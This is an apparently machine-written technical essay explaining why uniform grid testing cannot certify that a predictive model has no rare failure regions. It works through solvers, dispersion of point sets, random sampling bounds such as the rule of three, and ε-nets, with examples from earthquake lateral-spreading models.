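# Why uniform grid search cannot certify the absence of rare failure regions, and when a solver is needed

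## What testing a model shows and what certifying it claims

Uniform grid search tests a predictive model by running it at every combination of evenly spaced values for each input and comparing each output with a rule the model ought to obey. The method suits models with a handful of numerical inputs, since it is simple to program and needs no access to the model's inner workings. When an output breaks the rule, the tester has found a fault. When none does, the tester knows that the model obeys the rule at the grid points. A fault can still lie between neighbouring points, so the tester cannot conclude that the model obeys the rule everywhere without knowing something more about the model.

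Formal verification instead uses a program called a verifier, or solver, which analyzes the model's formula over a whole region of inputs at once. In some cases it can prove that no input in the region breaks the rule. Such proofs can take a great deal of computing time, and for many large models they are infeasible. Whether a grid is enough therefore depends on what the tester wants to claim.

### A model with two inputs

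A small invented model is enough to define the terms. It predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, as do the models studied in Kumar (2026), *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. Its two inputs are the groundwater depth, d, in metres, and the peak ground acceleration, a, as a fraction of gravity. The model adds two numbers. The first is +0.3 if d is less than 5.2 and −0.4 otherwise, and the second is +0.2 if a is at least 0.45 and −0.5 otherwise. If the sum, f(d, a), is above zero, the model predicts sliding. Kumar's main model works the same way but has 100 decision trees, each of which contributes a constant that depends on which side of certain thresholds the inputs fall.

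The *input domain* is the set of inputs that a claim about the model covers. Here it is a rectangle, with depths from 0 to 6 metres and accelerations from 0.3 to 0.6. Kumar's own domain contains 7,289 of the 7,291 Christchurch sites in his dataset, so his proofs do not cover the other two.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the model must do for every input in the domain that meets a stated condition. Shaken soil rarely slides at the surface when the groundwater is deep, so Kumar requires that a model never predict sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. For the small model, this means that if d > 5, then f(d, a) ≤ 0. The inputs that meet the condition form the *premise region*, a strip covering one sixth of the domain. No prediction outside the strip can break the specification.

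Inside the strip, when d lies between 5 and 5.2 and a is at least 0.45, the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the model predicts sliding. This rectangle is the *failure region*, the set of inputs in the domain at which the model breaks the specification. The region fills one sixtieth of the domain. Its *width*, or extent along one feature, is 0.2 metres in depth and 0.15 in acceleration. Any point in the region, such as d = 5.1 and a = 0.5, is a *counterexample*.

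A *certificate* is a proof that no counterexample exists in the domain. The small model has no certificate for this specification, but it would have a short one if the threshold moved from 5 metres to 5.2. Wherever d exceeds 5.2, the depth term is −0.4. The acceleration term is at most 0.2, so the sum is at most −0.2. This proof covers every input in the new premise region without running the model, but it requires the model's formula.

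A certificate establishes only that the model meets the specification. Kumar states explicitly that his proofs do not establish whether a prediction matches the real ground. For example, a model that predicted "no sliding" for every site would satisfy the groundwater specification.

### One witness against infinitely many inputs

Write X for the input domain, P(x) for the specification's condition and Q(f(x)) for the requirement on the output. The claim that some input fails is then

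∃ x ∈ X : P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)),

which reads "there is an x in X that meets the condition and whose output breaks the requirement". The claim that no input fails is

∀ x ∈ X : P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

or "every x in X that meets the condition has an output that satisfies the requirement". Each formula is the negation of the other, so exactly one of them is true of any given model. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how verifiers exploit this: they search for an input that makes the "some input fails" formula true, and if they can show that none exists, they have proved the other one.

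Proving that a model fails on some input requires very different evidence from proving that it never fails. For the first claim, one witness (a counterexample) is enough, and anyone can check it by running the model once. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers relies on this check. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answer to a problem in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers credit the one that claims a violation only if it supplies a valid counterexample, which they check by running the network on that input themselves. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10. No equally quick check exists for the claim that nothing fails, so under this rule a false proof is discovered only when a rival tool finds a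 counterexample.

Passing tests, however many, do not prove that a model always satisfies its specification. For any finite list of inputs at which a model satisfies its specification, a second model can match it on every listed input and fail somewhere in between. Both models produce the same test results, so the tester cannot distinguish them from those results alone. To rule out the second model, the tester needs more information, such as the model's formula or a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input (a *Lipschitz constant*).

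In August 1969 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs in a program but never show their absence, and concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* gives the reasoning. If people treat a mechanism as a black box, knowing only its inputs and outputs, they can establish its correctness only by trying every input. Dijkstra's example was the multiplication circuit of his university's computer, which took two 27-bit numbers. Checking all 2^54 possible multiplications at 2^14 per second would have taken about 30,000 years.

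The example also contains an exception to the rule. If the set of inputs is finite, testing all of them is a proof, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. Strictly speaking, every model on a digital computer has a finite set of inputs. In the common 32-bit number format, about 1.07 billion values lie between 0 and 1, and a tester could run a one-input model on all of them. With two such inputs there are about 10^18 combinations, which would take some 36 years to test at a billion runs per second, and each further input multiplies the count by about another billion. For most models, it is therefore more useful to treat the domain as infinite, as the formulas do. This also has a drawback for solvers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which describes a standard language for specifications, points out that solvers often treat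 a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds.

### Grids, random draws, directed search and solvers

A *uniform grid* tests each feature at evenly spaced values, and the distance between neighbouring values is the *spacing*. The tester needs only the model's outputs and a *budget*, which is the number of model runs or the computing time the test may use. The result is either one or more counterexamples or a list of passes. On the two-input model, a grid with a depth every half metre and an acceleration every 0.05 has 13 × 7 = 91 points, and none of them fails. The depths nearest the failure region are 5.0 metres, which the condition d > 5 just excludes, and 5.5 metres, which is beyond the region.

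*Uniform random sampling* draws each test input at random, with equal probability everywhere in the domain. It also needs only the model's outputs, and returns counterexamples or a count of passes. But because the points are random, a long run of passes puts a statistical limit on the share of the domain that can fail. By the "rule of three", that limit is about 3 divided by the number of draws, at 95% confidence. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) observes that random testing generally makes no use of earlier trials, so the search does not improve as it runs.

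*Directed search* uses earlier results, or the gradients of the model (the slopes of its output with respect to each input), to move towards failures without covering the whole domain. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to define a cost function that measures how close a run came to breaking the specification. For a collision-avoidance system, this might be the smallest distance between two aircraft, which the search then tries to reduce. Directed search can be very effective. In the experiments in *Fast Falsification*, the proposed algorithm caught every case that the other verification tools reported as unsafe. But the paper also warns that when the algorithm stops without finding a counterexample, one may still exist. Gradients are also no help on the two-input model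 above, because its output is constant on each of four rectangles and so has zero slope almost everywhere.

A *solver* needs the model's full formula, with every weight and threshold. It returns a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer in the time allowed. Kumar used an *SMT solver*, which handles logical formulas containing arithmetic. Many solvers for neural networks instead compute bounds on the output over a region and split the region where the bounds are too loose. A solver is *sound* if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the faster methods are sound but incomplete, because they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. Researchers often run a directed search for counterexamples alongside such a solver, as in *Verification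 of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), and treat the cases with neither a proof nor a counterexample as a measure of how much the solver leaves undecided.

### A failure region between the grid points

Suppose a model has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and fails only when x is between 0.5012 and 0.5038. The tester does not know this and starts with a grid of 101 points, then refines it.

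| Grid points | Spacing | Grid points nearest the failure region | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.51 | none |
| 201 | 0.005 | 0.500 and 0.505 | none |
| 1,001 | 0.001 | 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 | 0.502 and 0.503 |

A grid of 201 points finds no failures, just like the grid of 101. A tester who stopped there would have 201 passes out of 201, the same result a flawless model would produce. The grid of 1,001 points does find the failure region, but only someone who already knew the region's width, 0.0026, could have predicted that. If the model failed only between 0.5012 and 0.5018 instead, all 1,001 points would pass too.

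On the same model, a single random draw has a 0.26% chance of landing in the failure region, wherever the region lies in the interval. How well a directed search does depends on the shape of the model's output. If the score moves gradually towards failure from far away on both sides, a search that follows the slope will arrive quickly from almost any starting point, but if the score stays flat until 0.5012 and then jumps, the search has no slope to follow. A complete solver with the formula and enough time will return a point in the region. The region's narrowness is not in itself an obstacle, because the solver does not rely on sampled points landing there. The solver's running time depends on the size and form of the formula.

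### Existence, extent and frequency

People who ask whether a model is safe may want to know whether any failure exists, how much of the domain fails, or how often the model will fail in use. In the one-input example, a failure exists and 0.26% of the domain fails. The failure rate in use depends on which inputs the model receives. If they are spread evenly over the interval, 0.26% of uses will fail. If half are spread evenly between 0.500 and 0.505 and the other half fall outside that band, 26% will fail, a hundred times as many. If no input exceeds 0.4, the model will never fail in use, even though the failure region still exists.

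A counterexample shows that a violation exists but gives very little information about how large the violating region is. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) gives the example of a model of 100 trees with two paths each, which has 2^100 combinations of paths. A solver query that finds a violation identifies just one of these combinations. Repeating the query for every combination is infeasible, so the paper proposes a separate procedure that grows a box of violating inputs one feature at a time, with some loss of precision in the result.

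Estimating how often a model fails requires a probability distribution over the inputs it will meet, which neither a grid nor a solver provides. Corso and colleagues treat estimating the failure probability as a separate task from finding a failure, and add a third task, finding the most likely failure, which also needs the distribution. When failures are rare, researchers often use importance sampling, which draws more test cases from the places where failures seem likely and then corrects for the imbalance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) is a recent attempt to attach error guarantees to such estimates. All of this depends on the assumed distribution. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, cautions that the assumption may not hold in practice and that probabilistic guarantees can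 miss rare events.

A certificate proves that no input in the domain causes a failure, so the share of the domain that fails is zero, as is the failure rate for any inputs drawn from it. A random sample with no failures limits the share of the domain that can fail, but it doesn't prove that no failures exist. It limits the failure rate in use only if the sample follows the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive.

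## Geometry: which regions a uniform grid misses

A failure region can cover much of the domain and still contain no grid point. Its width along each feature matters more than its volume, because a grid tests only a few values of each feature, even when it has many points in total.

### The empty slab between neighbouring grid planes

Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 turns a box-shaped domain with d features into the unit cube, where a region's volume is its share of the domain. A uniform grid with m evenly spaced values per feature, including both ends, has spacing h = 1/(m − 1) and requires N = m^d model runs.

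Every grid point has a first coordinate of 0, h, 2h and so on up to 1. The inputs whose first coordinate lies strictly between two neighbouring values, say 4h and 5h, therefore form a slab that contains no grid point. The slab has width h along the first feature and width 1 along all the others, so its volume is h × 1^(d−1) = h for any number of features d.

With nine features and ten values of each, the grid has a billion points and a spacing of 1/9. A model could fail at every input in the slab between two adjacent grid values of one feature, which is one ninth of the domain, and still pass all billion tests. There are 81 such slabs, nine for each feature. The billion points share only ten values of the first feature, so the grid amounts to ten tests for a failure that depends on that feature alone. Moving the ten values does not help much, since any ten values leave a gap of at least 1/11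 between 0 and 1. Reducing the slab's width to 1/100 requires 101 values per feature, or about 10^18 points.

Regions of this shape arise easily in decision-tree models such as Kumar's, whose output changes only at thresholds on single features. If a specification starts to apply at one value and the model's nearest threshold is slightly beyond it, the failure region can be the thin strip between the two. In the two-input model, this strip lies between 5 and 5.2 metres.

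### The chance that a shifted grid hits a box

Whether a grid hits a thin region depends on where the grid's planes fall. To quantify this, we shift the whole grid along each feature by an independent random amount between 0 and h, and take the failure region to be a box with widths w₁, …, w_d.

Along the first feature, the grid values are h apart. If w₁ is at least h, one of them must fall inside the box's side. If w₁ is smaller, a value falls inside for a fraction w₁/h of the possible shifts. The chance is therefore min(1, w₁/h). The box contains a grid point only if this happens along every feature, and the shifts are independent, so the chance of a hit is

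min(1, w₁/h) × min(1, w₂/h) × … × min(1, w_d/h).

The shift also moves an outer layer of points outside the cube along each feature. This wastes part of the budget but does not change the formula for a box inside the cube.

No factor can exceed 1, so width beyond the grid spacing along one feature cannot make up for narrowness along another. With two features and a spacing of 0.1, the grid is certain to hit a square with sides of 0.1. It has only a 10% chance of hitting a strip of length 1 and width 0.01, which has the same area. One thin side is enough to make a miss likely, and more thin sides make it likelier. With nine features, the chance of a hit is 50% if the region is half a spacing wide along one feature and at least a full spacing wide along the rest. It falls to 1 in 512 if the region is half a spacing wide along all nine.

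The average number of hits can hide this. A shifted grid with nine features and a spacing of 0.1 has a billion points in the cube. A slab of width 0.01 contains 10 million of them on average, in proportion to its volume. But nine shifts out of ten put no points in the slab, and the tenth puts in 100 million at once. (A billion independent random draws would be practically certain to hit it.)

### The budget for a guaranteed hit

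A grid with spacing no larger than w hits every cube-shaped region of side w, boundary included. That takes 1/w + 1 values per feature.

| Side w | Values per feature | Budget, d = 2 | Budget, d = 4 | Budget, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 121 | 14,641 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 10,201 | 1.04 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 | 1.00 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^30 |

At a billion runs per second, the three budgets for ten features would take 26 seconds, 3,500 years and 32 trillion years.

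No arrangement of points can guarantee a hit in every small cube with fewer tests than a grid. For w = 0.1, the tester can drop the two end values and keep 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, which still guarantees a hit and reduces the number of tests for ten features to 9^10, about 3.5 billion. This is the minimum because nine intervals of length 0.1 fit between 0 and 1 without touching, so 9^10 separate cubes fit in the domain, and each needs its own test point. Grids do poorly on regions that are thin along some features and wide along others.

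### Finer grids that miss what coarser grids hit

Adding points to a grid does not always improve the test. Suppose a model has ten features and fails when the first lies between 0.499 and 0.501. A grid with three values per feature (0, 0.5 and 1) has 59,049 points and finds the failure. A grid with 100 values per feature has 10^20 points but misses it, since its nearest values are 49/99 ≈ 0.495 and 50/99 ≈ 0.505.

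This happens because a grid with an odd number of values per feature always includes 0.5, while a grid with an even number has its nearest values half a spacing to either side. An even grid therefore misses this region unless it has at least 502 values per feature. A grid always hits a region at least as wide as its spacing, but whether it hits a narrower one also depends on where the region sits between the grid planes.

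In practice, alignment is often worse than random because people choose round numbers for both the grid and the specification. The 91-point grid missed the two-input model's failure region because that region starts just beyond the grid plane at 5 metres. The region is 0.2 metres wide and the grid spacing is 0.5 metres, so shifting the grid by a random amount would have given a 40% chance of a hit. The other feature doesn't reduce this chance, because the region is wider than the grid spacing along it.

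If each refinement divides the grid spacing by a whole number, so that the new m − 1 is a multiple of the old m − 1, the new grid contains every point of the old one and no failure already found is lost. Such grids are called nested. Grids with 3, 5, 9 and 17 values per feature are nested, as were the grids of 101, 201 and 1,001 points in the one-input example. A tester can also reuse the earlier results, but with many features this saves very little work. Going from 101 to 201 values for each of ten features multiplies the number of points by about 970, so the old points make up only about a thousandth of the new grid. Nesting doesn't guarantee that the finer grid will find new failures, because there is still an empty slab between every two neighbouring planes.

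### Round regions and the covering distance

A failure region need not be thin to escape a grid. The centre of a grid cell differs from each corner of the cell by h/2 along every feature, so by Pythagoras its distance from the nearest grid point is

√(d × (h/2)²) = h√d/2.

A grid's *covering distance* is the greatest distance from any input in the domain to the nearest test point. For a fixed spacing h, it grows with the number of features, from h for four features to 1.5h for nine and 5h for a hundred. A ball-shaped region centred in a cell can have any radius up to this distance without containing a grid point.

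For the billion-point grid with nine features, the covering distance is 1/6. A ball of that radius (without its surface) can fit between the grid points without containing any, even though it spans three grid spacings, a third of the domain, along every feature. A cube of that width would contain many grid points, but they would all lie towards its corners, outside the ball. In nine dimensions the ball fills only about a third of a millionth of the domain, yet a billion random draws would land in it more than 300 times on average.

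There is a limit to how much better placement can reduce the covering distance. Balls of that radius around the N test points must together cover the whole cube, so each must have a volume of at least 1/N. For nine features and a billion points, the radius must be at least 0.088, about half the grid's value. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, point out that the covering distance of any method shrinks at best in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 2^d times as many points. This limit also applies to directed search, because Malherbe and Vayatis prove that a search can be relied on to approach the maximum of every function with a finite Lipschitz constant only if its test points eventually come arbitrarily close to every input.

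In high dimensions, a single test also covers a very small part of the domain. *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues, 2024) studies a search that uses a known Lipschitz constant to rule out a ball around each tested point. In its example, one test can rule out at most 78% of the domain with two features, 16% with five and 0.2% with ten. With fifty features, the maximum is a fraction of 1.5 × 10^−28, and the search becomes practically the same as drawing points at random.

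### Dispersion and better-placed points

A point set's *dispersion* is the volume of the largest axis-parallel box that contains none of its points. *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families* (Trödler, Volec and Vybíral, 2025) traces the idea to work by Hlawka, Niederreiter, and Rote and Tichy. If a model passes at every point of a set, its failure region cannot contain an axis-parallel box with volume greater than the set's dispersion.

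The uniform grid's dispersion, the volume of its largest empty box, is exactly the grid spacing h. A box contains a grid point whenever each of its sides contains a grid value, so an empty box must have at least one side that fits between neighbouring values. The largest such box is a slab that fills the gap between two neighbouring values of one feature and spans the full range of the others. With N points and d features, h = 1/(N^(1/d) − 1), which is of order N^(−1/d). With nine features, halving h takes about 500 times as many points.

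Other point sets do far better. The smallest example needs two points per feature, with that feature's coordinate set to 1/4 or 3/4 and every other coordinate set to 1/2. With nine features this gives 18 points, and every box with a volume above 1/4 contains at least one of them. Such a box has at most one side of length 1/2 or less, since two would limit its volume to 1/4. Each of its other sides contains 1/2 and also 1/4 or 3/4. The short side, if there is one, is longer than 1/4, so it contains 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If every side contains 1/2, the box contains a point with 1/4 or 3/4 on one of the long sides and 1/2 everywhere else. Otherwise the short side contains 1/4 or 3/4, and the box contains the point with that value on the short side and 1/2 everywhere else. A full grid with the values 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 has the same dispersion but needs 3^9 = 19,683 points.

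These 18 points are the simplest case of a *sparse grid*, which keeps a small, carefully chosen subset of a full grid's points. In two dimensions, *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) gives a sparse grid of 32 points whose largest empty box has area 1/16. Removing any one of those points leaves an empty box of area 1/8. A uniform grid of 36 points, six values by six, leaves an empty strip of area 1/5. For more features, *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points* (Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues, 2019) lists a general bound for sparse grids that (2d)^k points are enough for a dispersion of ε, where d is the number of features and k is log₂(1/ε) − 1, rounded up. With nine features, 5,832 points are enough to match the dispersion of 1/9 that the uniform grid reaches with a billion.

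*Low-discrepancy* point sets, which are designed so that the number of points in every box is nearly proportional to its volume, achieve a better rate as the budget grows. The classic example in two dimensions is the van der Corput set, whose points are numbered k = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The first coordinate of point k is k/n. The second is k written in binary with its digits reversed and placed after the binary point, so 6, which is 110 in binary, becomes 0.011, or 3/8. Unlike a grid, the set never repeats a value of either feature.

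*On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (Dumitrescu and Jiang, 2009) proves that the largest empty rectangle in this set has an area below 4/n. The proof divides the vertical axis into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. For any empty rectangle, the longest of these intervals that fits inside its vertical side has some length 2^(−q). The side is shorter than 4 × 2^(−q), because otherwise an interval of twice the length would fit. The points at heights within that interval are exactly those whose numbers k end in the same q binary digits. They recur every 2^q points, so their horizontal spacing is 2^q/n, and the empty rectangle can be no wider than that. Its area is therefore less than 4/n. For 10,000 points the limit is 0.0004, while a uniform grid of 10,000 points leaves an empty strip of area 1/99, about 25 times as large.

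The Halton–Hammersley set extends the construction to d features by reversing the digits of k in a different prime base for each additional feature. Dumitrescu and Jiang prove that its dispersion is less than 2^(d−1) × p₁p₂…p_(d−1)/n, where the p's are the first d − 1 primes. For a fixed number of features this is of order 1/n, but the constant grows very fast with d. With nine features it is about 2.5 billion, so the bound for a billion points is 2.5, which is uninformative because the whole cube has volume 1. With a trillion points the bound falls to 0.0025. The largest uniform grid with at most a trillion points has 21 values per feature and still leaves an empty slab of volume 0.05.

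Mathematicians have since proved that much better sets exist. Arman and Litvak (2024), in *Minimal dispersion on the cube and the torus*, show that 16e·d·ln ln(8/ε)/ε points can achieve a dispersion of ε. They start from a finite list of boxes such that every box of volume ε contains one on the list. They scatter random points, which hit most of the listed boxes, then add one point to each box still empty. For nine features and a billion points, their formula gives a dispersion of about 1.1 millionths, roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the grid's. But the list could then contain up to about 7 × 10^29 boxes, far too many to check one by one, so the proof does not provide usable coordinates. Purely random points require no such list and come close, with an expected dispersion of at most 1.6 millionths by the formula of Hinrichs and colleagues.

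No arrangement of points can reduce the dispersion to zero. Planes through the n points, all perpendicular to one feature's axis, cut the cube into at most n + 1 empty slabs, so the largest has a volume of at least 1/(n + 1). Dumitrescu and Jiang raise this lower bound slightly, to 5/(4(n + 5)). The table compares the results for nine features and a budget of a billion points.

| Point set | Largest empty box, as a share of the domain |
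|---|---|
| Uniform grid | exactly 1/9 |
| Halton–Hammersley set | no useful limit from the proved bound |
| Sparse grid (at most 612 million points) | at most 1/256 |
| Best set, by Arman and Litvak's existence proof | at most about 1.1 × 10^−6 |
| Any set at all | at least 1.25 × 10^−9 |

The last two rows differ by almost a factor of a thousand, and the true minimum lies between them. Even ideal placement needs a larger budget as features are added. In *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set*, Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf (2015) were the first to prove that the smallest achievable dispersion for a given budget must eventually grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of features. Trödler and colleagues have since shown that, for small enough ε, the necessary budget is at least of order √d/ε.

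### What better placement leaves unproved

Low dispersion protects against thin slabs only if they are parallel to the axes. The diagonal strip of the unit square in which two features differ by less than 0.01 fills about 2% of the square, but the largest axis-parallel box inside it has an area of only 0.0001. The van der Corput bound for 10,000 points is 0.0004, so it does not guarantee that a point lands in the strip. Failure regions of this kind are plausible in neural networks, whose outputs depend on weighted sums of the features. For random points, tilting the region makes only a moderate difference. *Maximal volume of convex bodies avoiding random points and lacunary dilates* (Peres and Yang, 2026) proves that the largest empty convex region of any shape and orientation has a volume close to d·ln N/N when N is large, compared with ln N/N for axis-parallel boxes.

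Dispersion also limits only the size of the largest single box inside the failure region, not the region's total volume. Many small failure regions could lie between the points and together fill almost the whole domain. At the extreme, a model could fail at every input except the N tested ones, even if those points have the smallest possible dispersion.

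## Probability: what a long run without failures shows

A long run of independent random draws without a failure puts an upper bound on the total size of the failure region, whatever its shape. The bound holds only at a stated level of confidence, and it never reaches zero.

### The chance that every test misses

Let p be the probability that one random test input lands in the failure region. When the tester draws uniformly, p is the region's share of the domain. One test misses with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that all N tests miss is

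(1 − p)^N.

The formula doesn't include the number of features or the region's shape, so a thin slab and a ball of the same volume are equally easy to hit.

To find the region with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs (1 − p)^N ≤ δ. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), it is enough that e^(−pN) ≤ δ, which means

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/p.

If a fraction p of the domain fails, finding a failure with 95% confidence takes about 3/p random draws, and 99.9% confidence takes about 6.9/p. The higher confidence therefore requires only about 2.3 times as many draws, but a region ten times rarer requires ten times as many. For 95% confidence, the one-input model that fails on 0.26% of its interval requires about 1,150 draws, while a region that fills a billionth of its domain requires about three billion.

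The average wait for the first failure is 1/p tests, but individual waits vary widely. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a controller to brake a simulated car in front of an obstacle, on a road with a patch of varying friction. After 15,000 training runs, they drew random starting conditions until the controller failed, and repeated the search ten times. The searches took between 518 and 131,188 runs, with an average of 30,298. If that average is close to the true one, a test of 15,000 runs has about a 61% chance of finding no failures.

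### The rule of three

In practice the tester knows N and wants to learn about p. A model with p = 3/N passes N tests in a row with probability just under e^(−3), or about 5%, and a model with a larger p passes even less often. After N passes, the tester can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that p is below 3/N.

Doctors use this rule of three for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can conclude only that the risk is below about 3%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that the standard formula for confidence limits fails when the event has never occurred. The formula derives the margin of error from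 the observed rate, so a rate of zero gives a margin of zero. Winkler and colleagues describe the rule of three as very accurate when N is large. At N = 30, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

A thousand passes put an upper limit of 0.3% on p, and a billion passes lower that limit to three in a billion. The limit never reaches zero, because for any N a model can have a failure region with p = 1/(100N) and still pass all N tests 99% of the time.

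The 95% describes how often the method works over many uses. Among a hundred models that each fail on 3/N of their inputs, about five will pass all N tests. A developer who tests a hundred versions and releases one that passes may well have picked a model that fails this often. The rule also requires inputs drawn independently of the model. If the developer repairs the model after each failure and reruns the same inputs, the final clean run is weak evidence about other inputs.

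The limit applies to the distribution that the tester sampled, and it can be adjusted for another distribution if the tester knows how far the two differ. If no part of the domain is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test, so the limit becomes 3c/N. When half of all uses fall evenly in a band that covers 0.5% of the domain, c is 100, and 100,000 passes limit the failure rate in use to 0.3% instead of 0.003%. If some inputs in use could never have appeared in the test, or if an attacker chooses the inputs, no finite c exists and the test gives no limit.

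A tester can also save effort by sampling only from the premise region, since draws outside it are wasted. In the two-input earthquake model, the failure region fills a sixtieth of the domain but a tenth of the premise region. To find it with 95% confidence, a tester needs 179 draws from the whole domain but only 29 from the premise region.

### Why a grid does not count as N draws

The rule of three does not apply to a uniform grid, because the formula (1 − p)^N assumes randomly chosen points, and the tester's choice of spacing fixes the position of every grid point. For the nine-feature model that passes a billion grid tests, the rule would put the failure region below three billionths of the domain, but the model fails throughout a slab that fills one ninth of it.

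Shifting the whole grid by a random amount makes part of the probability argument valid again. The domain divides into N cubic cells of side h, the grid spacing, and the shifted grid has one point in each. Each point is equally likely to fall anywhere in its cell, so the share of grid points that fail averages p. But a single random shift determines the positions of all N points, so they can all miss the failure region together.

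The grid hits the failure region if the shift lands on a position within the cell that contains failures in at least one of the grid's cells. These positions make up a share of at least p of the cell, because the failure region fills at least that share of some cell. The share is exactly p if the region occupies the same part of every cell. Without knowledge of the region's shape, a clean pass on a shifted grid therefore guarantees no more than one random draw without a failure. At 95% confidence, it shows only that p is below 95%, however many points the grid has.

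Stratified sampling, which shifts each point independently within its own cell, restores the rule of three in full. If the failure region fills a share pᵢ of cell i, the chance that every test misses is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ. For a given average, a product is largest when its terms are equal, so this chance is at most (1 − p)^N. Like a grid, stratified sampling also hits every region that contains a whole cell.

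### Grids and random draws at equal budget

Take a box-shaped failure region with widths w₁, …, w_d, and write rᵢ = wᵢ/h for each width measured in grid spacings. With N = (1/h)^d tests, both methods put the same average number of points in the box:

λ = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_d.

The randomly shifted grid hits the box with probability min(1, r₁) × … × min(1, r_d), and independent draws hit it with probability close to 1 − e^(−λ). The table compares these probabilities for four features, a grid spacing of 0.01 and 100^4 (100 million) tests.

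| Widths of the failure region | Average hits, λ | Shifted grid | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × 1 × 1 × 1 (slab) | 100,000 | 10% | practically certain |
| 0.001 × 0.001 × 1 × 1 | 100 | 1% | practically certain |
| 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 4 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.01 on every side | 1 | certain | 63% |
| 0.005 on every side | 0.06 | 6.3% | 6.1% |

The grid has the largest advantage over random draws on compact regions about one grid spacing wide along every feature. Both methods are about equally poor at finding much smaller cubes, and both are almost sure to find much larger ones. Random draws do better than the grid when a region is thin along some features and long along others, because the length makes up for the thinness.

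For any box, the grid's chance of a hit exceeds that of random draws by at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, and it reaches that margin only when the average number of hits is 1 and no side is longer than the grid spacing. Random draws can beat the grid by almost 100 points. A tester who does not know the shape of the failure region should therefore prefer random draws or, better still, stratified sampling, which makes one random draw in each cell. Stratified sampling is practically certain to hit the slab in the first row, and it hits the cube with sides of 0.01 at least 64% of the time.

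### Hitting every region of a simple family

The formula (1 − p)^N applies to one failure region, fixed before the tester draws the points. A stronger aim is an *ε-net* for a family of regions, which is a set of points that hits every region in the family with volume above ε. For axis-parallel boxes, an ε-net is a set with dispersion at most ε.

If the family had only M members, the calculation would be short. Each member with a volume of at least ε escapes N random draws with a probability of at most e^(−εN), so the chance that any of them escapes is at most M × e^(−εN). There are infinitely many boxes, but a finite list can stand in for them, as in Arman and Litvak's proof. Rudolf (2017), in *An Upper Bound of the Minimal Dispersion via Delta Covers*, uses a list of at most (12e/ε)^(2d) boxes, chosen so that every box with a volume above ε contains a listed box with a volume of at least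 ε/2. If the draws hit all the listed boxes of that size, they hit every box above ε. With confidence 1 − δ, this takes

N = (2/ε) × [2d × ln(12e/ε) + ln(1/δ)]

draws. For four features, boxes of a thousandth of the domain and 95% confidence, N is about 172,000, and for nine features it is about 380,000. A uniform grid needs about 10^12 points for four features and 10^27 for nine to reach the same dispersion.

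One region of that size, fixed in advance, takes only 3,000 draws. Some of the extra draws are unavoidable, even for a simpler family of regions. If the domain is cut into 1,000 equal slabs, hitting all of them takes about 7,500 draws on average. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which most of the draws go to finding the last few missing coupons. Hinrichs and colleagues use this argument to prove that N random points leave an empty box with an average volume of at least ln(N)/(9N).

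For other families, the number of test points needed depends on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points from which members of the family can pick out every subset. For boxes it is 2d. In two dimensions, a rectangle can pick out any subset of four points arranged as a diamond, but with five points, any rectangle containing the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the rest. Rudolf quotes an older result that 8D × log₂(13/ε)/ε points are enough for a family of VC dimension D. The family of all unions of boxes has infinite VC dimension and no finite ε-net, because for any finite set of test points, some union of boxes avoids them all and still fills almost the whole domain.

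A tester can reuse the 172,000 points of the ε-net for any number of models, including models trained later. Any model that passes at every point has no failure box larger than a thousandth of the domain, and the 95% confidence covers all the models at once. For a single model fixed before the points are drawn, the rule of three gives a far stronger bound, because 172,000 passes limit its whole failure region to about 17 millionths of the domain.

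### When reading the weights beats sampling inputs

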